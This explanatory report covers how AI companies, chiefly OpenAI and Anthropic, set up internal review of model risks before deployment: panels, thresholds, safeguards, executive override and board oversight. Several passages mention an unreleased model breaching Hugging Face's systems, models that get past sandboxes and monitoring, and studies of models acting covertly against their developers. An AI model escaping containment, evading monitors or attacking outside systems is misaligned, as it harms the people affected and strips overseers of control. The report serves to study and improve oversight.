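# Hazard-specific and general-purpose internal review of AI systems before deployment

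## What internal review is and how its remit can differ

In internal review, people at the company that built an AI model examine its risks and safeguards before the company decides to release or use it. A standing review panel usually does this work, though a company may call it a group, council, board or committee. The panel's remit is the set of harms, models and decisions that the company assigns to it. Some panels have a narrow remit, such as the risk that a model could help someone with biological weapons. Others review several severe dangers together, or safety as a whole.

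Much of what outsiders know about internal review comes from the safety policies that AI companies publish. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All twelve policies include some form of accountability for carrying them out, but the harms they cover differ a good deal.

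### From finished training to release

Suppose a developer has just finished training a chatbot with a good knowledge of biology. Its staff have already written a threat model, a description of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what the AI system would add. In their threat model, a person with some scientific training wants to make a known pathogen and gets stuck in the laboratory. The chatbot might explain why an experiment failed. Uplift is how much further the person gets with the chatbot than with other available tools.

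From the threat model the developer derives a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, includes a real threshold for nearly this case. A model reaches the "High" level when it gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A later baseline would include earlier chatbots, so each new model could look like a small step.

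The first job is to test what the chatbot can do at its most helpful, so OpenAI has testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best supporting software they have. Its biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Automated tests come first. If their results leave doubt, slower work can follow, such as attacks on the model by human experts or studies in a real laboratory. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

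Reviewing the evidence is a separate job. The panel reads the testers' report and judges whether the chatbot has crossed the threshold. A score alone does not settle this, since the test may have been too easy or the testers may not have drawn out everything the chatbot can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 policy written to meet Californian and European rules, reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because the company could not rule it out.

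If the chatbot is over the threshold, the panel considers the safeguards, which are the measures that lower the risk. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and block the accounts involved, restrict access to vetted people, and protect the model's files from theft. The residual risk is what remains with these safeguards in place. Suppose a hundred people try to misuse the chatbot, refusals stop ninety-five of them, and monitoring catches four of the other five in time, so one person still gets help. (These numbers are made up, and real safeguards tend to fail together because someone skilled enough to get round the refusals may also know how to avoid the monitoring.) How bad this is depends on facts that testing the chatbot can't reveal, such as how many people would try to misuse it and how many of them could finish the work in a laboratory.

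Residual risk is therefore harder to measure than capability. OpenAI used to estimate it by rerunning the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on. In 2025 it dropped this method as flawed, and it now assesses each safeguard separately. A likely reason is that a model that refuses every test question gets a low score and looks safe, even if a persistent attacker could later get it to answer.

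At OpenAI, the panel, called the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees that decision and can review it and ask for reports, but it is the board itself that can reverse it.

The last job, auditing, concerns the process more than the model. An auditor checks whether the testers, the panel and the executives followed the company's policy, and whether the process works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that internal auditors report directly to the board or management body, so they do not depend on the people whose work they check. Companies do not always make clear what these audits cover. Microsoft's policy on severe AI risks provides for independent internal audit,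 but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it half marks on this point because the auditors might check only procedure, not whether the controls reduce risk.

In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs, which the definition of internal review allows. But if the testing team also decides on release, no one outside the team checks whether its tests were too weak.

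### Review before internal use

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the public ever gets it. It often starts well before a release decision. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts the usual gap at weeks or months. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

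This gap matters little for the threat model of the stranded novice, because the novice cannot use the chatbot until it is released. For other harms, a review just before release comes too late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A decision about whether to release that model could not have prevented the breach. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

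OpenAI's thresholds already allow for this in part. At the High level, a model needs safeguards against misuse before the company releases it. The Critical level, above High, covers abilities that could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model named Astra was the first it had placed at this level, for cybersecurity. The designation required stronger safeguards.

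By November 2026, OpenAI had described a fuller sequence in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Anthropic also has a review before internal deployment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers this review in the chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That placement makes sense because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use.

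Some developers don't have to review internal deployment and external release with the same care. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies what they require before broad internal deployment. The answer options ranged from no formal requirements to the same effort as for external release. OpenAI answered by pointing to its rule on Critical models. A remit therefore has to specify which decisions it covers as well as which harms, because a panel may cover every severe risk and still have no say until a product is ready for customers.

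The remit also has to specify which models it covers. OpenAI's 2025 policy applies to every frontier model (one of its most capable) that it plans to release, and to some systems that only its staff use. A significant change to an existing model, such as releasing its files or letting customers train it further, can trigger another review. A smaller model derived from one already found to be below the High level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. These rules may change soon, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios.

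### The two kinds of review

A hazard-specific review covers one category of harm, such as biological misuse. In a general-purpose review, a single body covers several categories of harm, or any harm.

In the second definition, the words "under one body" distinguish general-purpose review from a set of hazard-specific reviews, which can cover the same dangers. A company with separate panels for biology, cyberattack and loss of control has three hazard-specific reviews, and somebody still has to combine their findings before a release. If the company instead has one panel for all three, it has one general-purpose review, and the panel itself weighs the dangers against one another.

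"One category of harm" can cover very different hazards. Many companies group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, although making a nerve agent and enriching uranium have little in common. OpenAI's 2025 policy joins biological and chemical weapons, uses biological tests as the indicator for both, and leaves nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate group for further research, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* puts all four back in one category. A sensible rule is to count hazards as one category if a company judges them against a single set of thresholds. By that rule a CBRN panel is hazard-specific, but it is still worth asking whether anyone on it knows about more than one of the four.

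### Four things that can be specialised

Hazard-specific and general-purpose review differ by definition only in which harms they cover. A company also chooses who sits on the panel, which tests supply the evidence, and who can stop a release. It can make each of these choices narrow or broad without changing the others.

Expertise is the easiest to separate from remit. A panel charged only with biological misuse might consist of managers and software engineers who read reports by biologists, while a panel charged with every severe risk might include a virologist. A broad remit doesn't require broad tests either. Most tests have to be specific, because a question that tests skill with pathogens can't also test skill in breaking into computers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a very narrow test. The company built an automated system to find ways round its classifiers,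 the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It wanted the system to match or beat all the outsiders it had offered rewards for doing the same. Anthropic compared the results with reward programmes on its biological filters that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. Evidence of this kind could go to a biology panel or to a general one.

The power to stop a release can also be limited to certain hazards. A company could let its biologists block a release on biological grounds and leave all other objections to an executive. It could also have specialists on every hazard but only let them advise. The table shows some possible combinations, all invented.

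| Arrangement | Harms in the remit | Members | Tests | Power to stop a release | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist panel with a veto | Biological misuse | Biologists | Biological | Can stop it on biological grounds | Hazard-specific |
| Managers' panel on biology | Biological misuse | Managers and engineers | Biological | Advises only | Hazard-specific |
| Broad advisory panel | Three listed severe risks | Mixed | A set for each risk | Advises only | General-purpose |
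| Broad panel with a specialist veto | Three listed severe risks | Mixed, including biologists | A set for each risk | Biologists can stop it on biological grounds; the panel advises on the rest | General-purpose |
| Panel with an open remit | Any harm | Mixed | A standard set, plus tests chosen for each model | Can stop it on any ground | General-purpose |

The first two arrangements have the same remit but would probably work very differently. A review called "hazard-specific" may lack expert reviewers, and one called "general-purpose" may have no power to block a deployment.

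### Hard cases

A general-purpose panel reviews several categories of risk, but its remit can still be narrow, as when it covers only three listed catastrophic risks. OpenAI's 2025 policy comes close to this case. Under it, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. The list could change, since OpenAI also names five areas for further study, and the panel can recommend changes to the policy when it sees the findings. But voter manipulation alone would not bring a model before the panel. OpenAI took persuasion off the list in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and deals with it through other rules and monitoring.

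A general panel that consults biologists is still a general panel, because its remit has not changed. OpenAI allows its panel to seek outside expert opinions, giving biological risk as an example. It treats these opinions as one part of the evidence and notes that the experts may know little about AI. If OpenAI made the biologists' opinion binding, the panel would still be general, but specialists would then have power over one hazard, as in the fourth row of the table.

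A biology team that tests but does not decide is harder to place. If it runs its tests and hands over the scores, it does no review in the sense used here, however expert its members are. Review begins when someone examines the evidence and recommends or decides. A biology team that ends its report with "do not release this model", and whose advice the company seeks every time, is a hazard-specific panel without the power to stop anything. OpenAI's first policy shows how thin the line can be. In 2023, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which was to run evaluations, forecast risks and send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Those reports were also to recommend changes that would help OpenAI plan ahead. The team tested, and it had a share in the advice, while the Group reviewed. (Whether the team survives is in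 dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, and OpenAI denies this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

A company's only product may be a biology-only model, meaning one trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, for biological tasks. All the company's reviews then concern biology, but whether they are hazard-specific depends on the panel's remit. A review is hazard-specific if the panel is asked to consider only biological misuse, even if the company has no other panel. If the remit covers any harm the model might do, the review is general-purpose, and members might also ask whether the model reveals private genetic data from its training set or whether a laboratory could be harmed by relying on a wrong prediction. In practice, the two kinds of panel may discuss almost the same things. Neither is a biosafety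 committee, which reviews biological experiments at a research institution before they begin.

Such a company may find the testing harder than the classification. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, acknowledges in a policy quoted by METR that there is less research on assessing and reducing the risks of biological design tools than on other routes to a biological threat. A threat model built around a novice who asks a chatbot for advice does not carry over easily to these tools, because the person to worry about may be an expert who needs no advice and wants a design that does not exist in nature.

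### What "general" usually means

Published policies mostly list the risks they cover. In METR's comparison of policies as they stood at the end of 2025, G42 covers biological threats and cyberattack, and Meta covers cybersecurity together with chemical and biological risks. Amazon and Microsoft each have three categories, and Google DeepMind has five, including harmful manipulation. Only a few companies go beyond catastrophic risks. Cohere includes discriminatory outputs and insecure computer code, and the chipmaker NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination on a large scale. These lists do not prove that a single panel at each company reviews every risk the policy covers.

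The list of risks can differ even between one company's documents. The *Preparedness Framework* has three categories, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four, which are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The list again includes manipulation, although OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a far lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses from a single incident. A statement that OpenAI reviews its models for "severe risks" could refer to either list.

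Some policies add a search for dangers not yet listed. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy written from the standpoint of a hypothetical developer, has the developer assess the same four categories and then identify any additional systemic risks of the model. A panel under such a policy has a wider remit than one with a fixed list, but it still looks only for large-scale harm, so it might never review a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to one person at a time.

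A panel that reviewed any kind of harm would cover that chatbot. It would consider small, frequent harms as well as disasters that may never happen, and it would need a way to compare them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not claim to cover every harm, and the company's other safety work deals with many that fall below the framework's bar of thousands of casualties. When a developer describes its review as general, the safest initial assumption is that one body examines several listed severe risks. A claim to review any harm needs separate evidence, such as a written remit without a list of harms, or a case in which the panel held back a model over an unlisted harm.

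## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the best-documented case of a single panel reviewing several severe risks. OpenAI created it in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, on 18 December 2023 according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. The framework also introduced limits on releasing or developing a model based on its level of risk.

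Version 2, released in April 2025, describes the Group's work in much more detail. OpenAI dropped the risk levels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its decisions, and kept High and Critical. It also gave the Group two main documents to read, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the new version, describes the members as internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI wants them to have a range of perspectives, but it reserves no seat for a biologist or a computer security specialist.

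### From threat model to recommendation

Before there is an AI model to review, staff write a threat model for each of the three areas that OpenAI tracks, and the Group reviews and approves it. The thresholds and tests follow from the threat model. In biology, OpenAI considers a novice who wants to make a known agent (the High level) and an expert who wants to develop a dangerous new one (the Critical level). If it had left out the expert, testers would have had no reason to check whether an AI model could help such a person, and the Group would have seen no evidence on the question.

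A new or updated deployment needs review under the framework if it could plausibly reach a threshold and no earlier report on safeguards covers the resulting risk. People can disagree about what is plausible, especially when the company has only updated an existing model, and the Group decides unclear cases.

Suppose the model is the earlier example of a chatbot with a good knowledge of biology. OpenAI has chosen in advance which automated test scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. If the Group finds that the chatbot has crossed the threshold, it recommends safeguards. If the scores stayed below the chosen levels, the Group can find that the chatbot has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which means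 the slower laboratory or expert tests, or any other work the Group wants done.

OpenAI gives no rule for how much doubt should lead to a deep dive. If the chatbot scored just below the threshold but testers saw a large gain after giving it a new search tool, the Group might order a laboratory study or let the result stand, depending on who its members were. OpenAI also lets the Group decide when to conduct deep dives on models that may be close to the Critical level.

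Work on safeguards can start before the Group makes a finding, as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Staff describe this work in a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to the safeguards against it, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the residual risk. They must also mention any notable limits of their information.

For the biology chatbot, staff could cite refusals, monitoring or restricted access as safeguards, each of which needs its own evidence. OpenAI suggests measuring how long it takes to fix a newly discovered way around the refusals, and whether a tester posing as an attacker can open a certain number of accounts without being detected. If the concern is that the model itself might cause harm, staff need different arguments, for example that it cannot carry out long tasks alone or that human and automated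 oversight would stop it.

The Group weighs this report against the model's level of capability and the threat model, consulting experts when needed. It also considers what other companies have released. If a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, another may add less risk than it otherwise would. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements in that case, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, says publicly what it is doing, and stays more protective than the competitor.

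At the end the Group has three choices:

- It can recommend deployment because it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.
- It can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend better ones or different conditions of release.

In the chatbot's case, different conditions might mean access for vetted laboratories only. The options don't include a permanent ban on release, although the third has much the same effect until someone can build adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wants the Group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable instruction for a panel that reviews many releases, but it means the reviewers have to take the company's schedule into account before leadership does.

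Because the same people read the reports on all three areas, they can notice when one danger weakens the protection against another. For example, OpenAI says in its description of cyber risk that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past sandboxing (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A separate biology panel might rely on monitoring to catch most misuse without learning that the model is good at evading it. However, a member who knows little about computer security might read both the biology and cyber reports and still miss the connection.

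### Opinions from outside

The Group can consult outside specialists to fill gaps in its own knowledge, but OpenAI does not require this, even for a model over a threshold. The specialists may know little about AI, but that hardly matters when they are judging whether a laboratory procedure described by the chatbot would work. A virologist is a less obvious person to ask whether the testers drew out the chatbot's full abilities, which may matter more to the result.

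Separately, if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing or stress tests of the safeguards, it will work with third parties when suitable ones are available. These testers produce new evidence rather than commenting on existing evidence, as the specialists do.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work with its internal models and systems. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

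None of these first assignments covers biological misuse, so they do not replace the specialist opinion the Group may request. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four assessor organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

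### Who has the last word

Leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) has a good deal of control over the Group. It appoints the members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, a post OpenAI expects to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the Group needs, so the chair's view that safeguards were adequate could become the Group's recommendation even if most members disagreed.

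Leadership makes the final decision and can reject the Group's recommendation or decide without the Group's participation. OpenAI says the Group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out the discussion. In emergencies, a fast track lets the Group handle a report urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and the Group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the framework doesn't commit it to publishing the Group's advice. Leadership could therefore release a model against that advice without outsiders learning of it.

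The next check is the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees leadership's decisions. Under the 2025 text of the framework, it cannot reverse those decisions itself. In October 2025, OpenAI finished converting into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors these agreements, explains that the committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee can now require measures to reduce risk, including halting a model's release. The framework has not been updated to reflect this power.

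Some evidence suggests that the committee uses that power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than a written rule, but he was describing his own committee, and little is known about which models or hazards were involved. It is also unclear from his testimony whether the committee was backing the Group's advice or had found problems the Group had missed.

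Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job properly. All its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the others who oversee the company's safety decisions for the nonprofit are also directors of the company. A part-time committee without staff probably has to rely heavily on what the company tells it, so the quality of the Group's reports matters even if leadership ignores the Group's advice.

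### An outdated framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had decided the document no longer suited the systems it was building, both because of the breach and because Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks every token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and requires roughly 20 per cent more computing. It was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

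That mistake exposes a weakness in the 2025 procedure. The Group bases its judgments on the reports it receives, and most of its fixed tasks come shortly before deployment. OpenAI allows earlier review only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could cause severe harm during development, so if the forecast is too low, the early review may never happen.

OpenAI had not yet updated its framework when it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update it before any model reached that level, and that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have drawn them from standards set beforehand. The campaign also credits the company with pausing some of its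 work on Astra in August and slowing the model's training. The published framework had no detailed standard for Critical safeguards that the Group could use to judge those proposed for Astra.

The rewriting was still under way on 28 September, when OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. It had introduced safety cases by 18 November, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest *Preparedness Framework* it has published.

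### Three stages of review

On 18 November, OpenAI published its account of the three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes without live internet access. It cannot yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends mostly on containment and monitoring, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. Once employees use the model for real work, OpenAI has to loosen containment and rely more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding systems. At every stage, the company assesses whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that it held back when it needed more time to meet its standards.

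These stages fill part of the gap left by the 2025 procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had recommended in July that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before rather than after broad internal use. A review between research and internal deployment meets that recommendation if the reviewers have the authority and time to reject a deployment.

The Group's role in the new process is less clear. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, the Group "is responsible for" assessing whether safeguards are sufficient. If the new wording is exact, a review that used to be required before deployment is now optional.

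The word "may" in the November text is weak evidence for this reading, because the text is an explanatory post that OpenAI has not presented as a replacement for the framework. The post also covers more decisions than the framework does, including each model's move from research to internal use, so OpenAI may mean that only the more serious ones go to the Group. The same "may" seems to apply to the committee's oversight, which OpenAI presumably cannot treat as optional because it accepted that oversight in its agreements with the two attorneys general. Most likely, either OpenAI worded the post loosely or the Group sees only some of the stage reviews. OpenAI could clear this up by saying who carries out each review and which findings must go to the Group.

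Not For Private Gain had raised similar doubts earlier in the year, objecting that the *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves out the Group's responsibility for threat models, thresholds and safeguards. However, OpenAI (2026) said when it published that framework that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach.

### Whether leadership should be able to override the Group

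The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI in its 2026 Index is to remove leadership's ability to override the Group. Seven outside experts graded nine AI developers for the Index and gave OpenAI a C, the second-highest overall grade. The Index used evidence only up to 3 June, so the recommendation was not a response to the Hugging Face breach.

The case for it is that a chief executive has to think about revenue, competitors and launch dates as well as safety, and under the present rules can overrule the people whose only task in the process is to assess the danger. California made a broader accusation when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the allegation.

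The breach does little to support the proposal. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the attack. The account does not describe leadership ignoring a warning from the Group. A veto over releases would have made no difference unless someone had brought these earlier decisions to the Group.

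OpenAI has published little defence of the override. The closest the framework comes is its remark about filibustering, which suggests a worry that a panel with a veto could block a decision simply by failing to reach one. A fuller defence would start from accountability, since one identifiable person now accepts the residual risk. If the Group had to agree, the chief executive could point to its approval after a disaster, and the Group could answer that it had only read the reports it was given. OpenAI's rule at least provides the "clear decision authority" that the Institute itself complains is sometimes missing from company frameworks.

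Clear authority could also belong to a panel rather than an executive. In its comments on Google DeepMind, the Institute objects that it is unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. A panel with a well-defined veto would meet the Institute's demands for both clear authority and independence from executives.

Speed is another argument for letting a single decision-maker override the Group, but it only justifies overrides that add restrictions. If OpenAI discovers that a released model is helping people make a pathogen, leadership should be able to withdraw it within the hour, without waiting for a meeting. Releasing a model that the Group considers unsafe is rarely that urgent. OpenAI could let leadership add restrictions alone but require the Group's agreement to release a model or loosen its safeguards. The main drawback is that a mistaken or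 overcautious Group could hold back a useful model, so there would have to be a way to appeal, perhaps to the Safety and Security Committee.

A veto would also give the Group less power than it appears to as long as leadership appoints the members and the chair. A chief executive who expected a refusal could wait for the one-year terms to end and choose more agreeable people. Longer terms, or appointment by the committee, would protect the Group's independence better than a veto alone. A smaller change would leave the decision with the chief executive but require leadership to give the committee written reasons whenever it goes against the Group's advice. OpenAI would also disclose this when it publishes the model's system card, which reports on the model's testing, risks and safeguards.

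## How other developers divide the work of review

At OpenAI, a panel makes recommendations to the chief executive, who decides. Anthropic's policy has no such panel. Staff experts write an assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive then makes the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risk. These two consider every danger the policy covers, so Anthropic's review is general-purpose, but most of the specialist knowledge goes into drafting the assessment.

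### Anthropic's process before 2026

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, required the board to approve safety tests in advance. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its best tests were changing too often, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

From then on, staff wrote a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below every capability threshold. If they couldn't make that case, Anthropic needed stronger safeguards, and a Safeguards Report explained why those safeguards were good enough. The chief executive and the officer decided whether to accept each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, saw the reports before a release but did not have to approve them.

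*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's old policy as a set of capability levels with required protections, backed by a commitment to pause. Under that policy, reviewing a chatbot with a good knowledge of biology meant answering two yes-or-no questions: had it crossed the biological threshold, and if so, did its safeguards meet the required standard? An outsider who learned of a release without the required safeguards would have known that Anthropic had broken its own rule.

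The method depended on tests with clear yes-or-no results. When Anthropic checked its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. It thought these faults posed minimal risk. By February 2026, it faced a harder problem. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

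In a pilot report finished in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) assessed the overall risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, although the model had not crossed the threshold that would have called for such a report. METR and an internal team that stress-tests the company's alignment work both reviewed the report.

### One report for many models

Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect in February 2026, and the company had amended it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 came into force. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all publicly released models, as well as any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research go well beyond those of models in earlier reports. It always covers internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

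At Anthropic, subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Their colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do so as well. The chief executive and the officer receive the report and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for any plans to develop or deploy models. The board and the Trust then get the report, the decision and the internal criticism.

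Each report has to cover at least four dangers. The first is that a model could help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second is that it could help a well-funded team develop new ones. The third is a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems, and the fourth is the automation of research, especially AI research. Cyberattack, one of OpenAI's three areas, is not required, though Anthropic can add other dangers. The experts estimate the residual risk for each danger and then give an overall level of risk. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify that overall risk.

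Different dangers call for different arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 chapter on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A biologist could contribute little to a review of either claim. The chapter also includes a review of the assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude might catch mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that models like Claude can be trusted.

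A company-wide report can reveal problems that a report on one model and one threshold would miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from Anthropic's August report, which disclosed that the filters had been off for eleven months. Staff reviewing a single new model might never have looked there, because the fault lay in how the company ran its safeguards. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A yes-or-no threshold cannot show a change of that size.

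The main drawback is timing, since Risk Reports do not accompany each release. If Anthropic releases the biology chatbot a month after a report, it has to publish a separate analysis only if the chatbot is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. Otherwise the public may wait until the next report, which could be five months away. A long series of small improvements should eventually trigger an analysis, because Anthropic compares each model with those it has analysed and not just with the one before. If an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it recognises them, and by then its staff may have been using the model for weeks.

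So somebody has to decide on many releases between reports. One of the officer's duties is to approve deployments, relying on the company's risk assessments. But Anthropic's policy has no step-by-step procedure for these approvals, as it does for Risk Reports.

Anthropic also gave up its fixed rule for stopping. It now separates the protections it plans to provide from those it thinks the whole industry should have, and it doesn't promise to meet the second set alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This may be true, but the change leaves much more to the judgment of the people in charge, who could be cautious or not. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports a cautious decision, in which the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei,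 the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer cannot alone approve going ahead with a risky model if the fact that other companies' models already pose a similar danger plays a major role in the decision. In that case, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's policy allows similar reasoning without moving the decision to the board. Anthropic's rule is better as written, but its policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they could avoid the extra approvals by justifying the decision on other grounds.

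### The officer, the board and the Trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, proposes changes to the company's responsible scaling policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, makes sure it has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. An employee who thought a release broke the policy might therefore have to complain to the person who approved it. To allow for this, Anthropic lets staff go instead to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

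Anthropic has no published rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would give the officer a veto. The strength of this veto depends on who appoints the officer and who can dismiss them, and the policy does not cover either.

The board mostly learns of decisions after the two executives have made them. It approves changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust, and gets quarterly updates on reported breaches. Like any board, it could presumably order the chief executive to withdraw a model, but the policy has no procedure for this.

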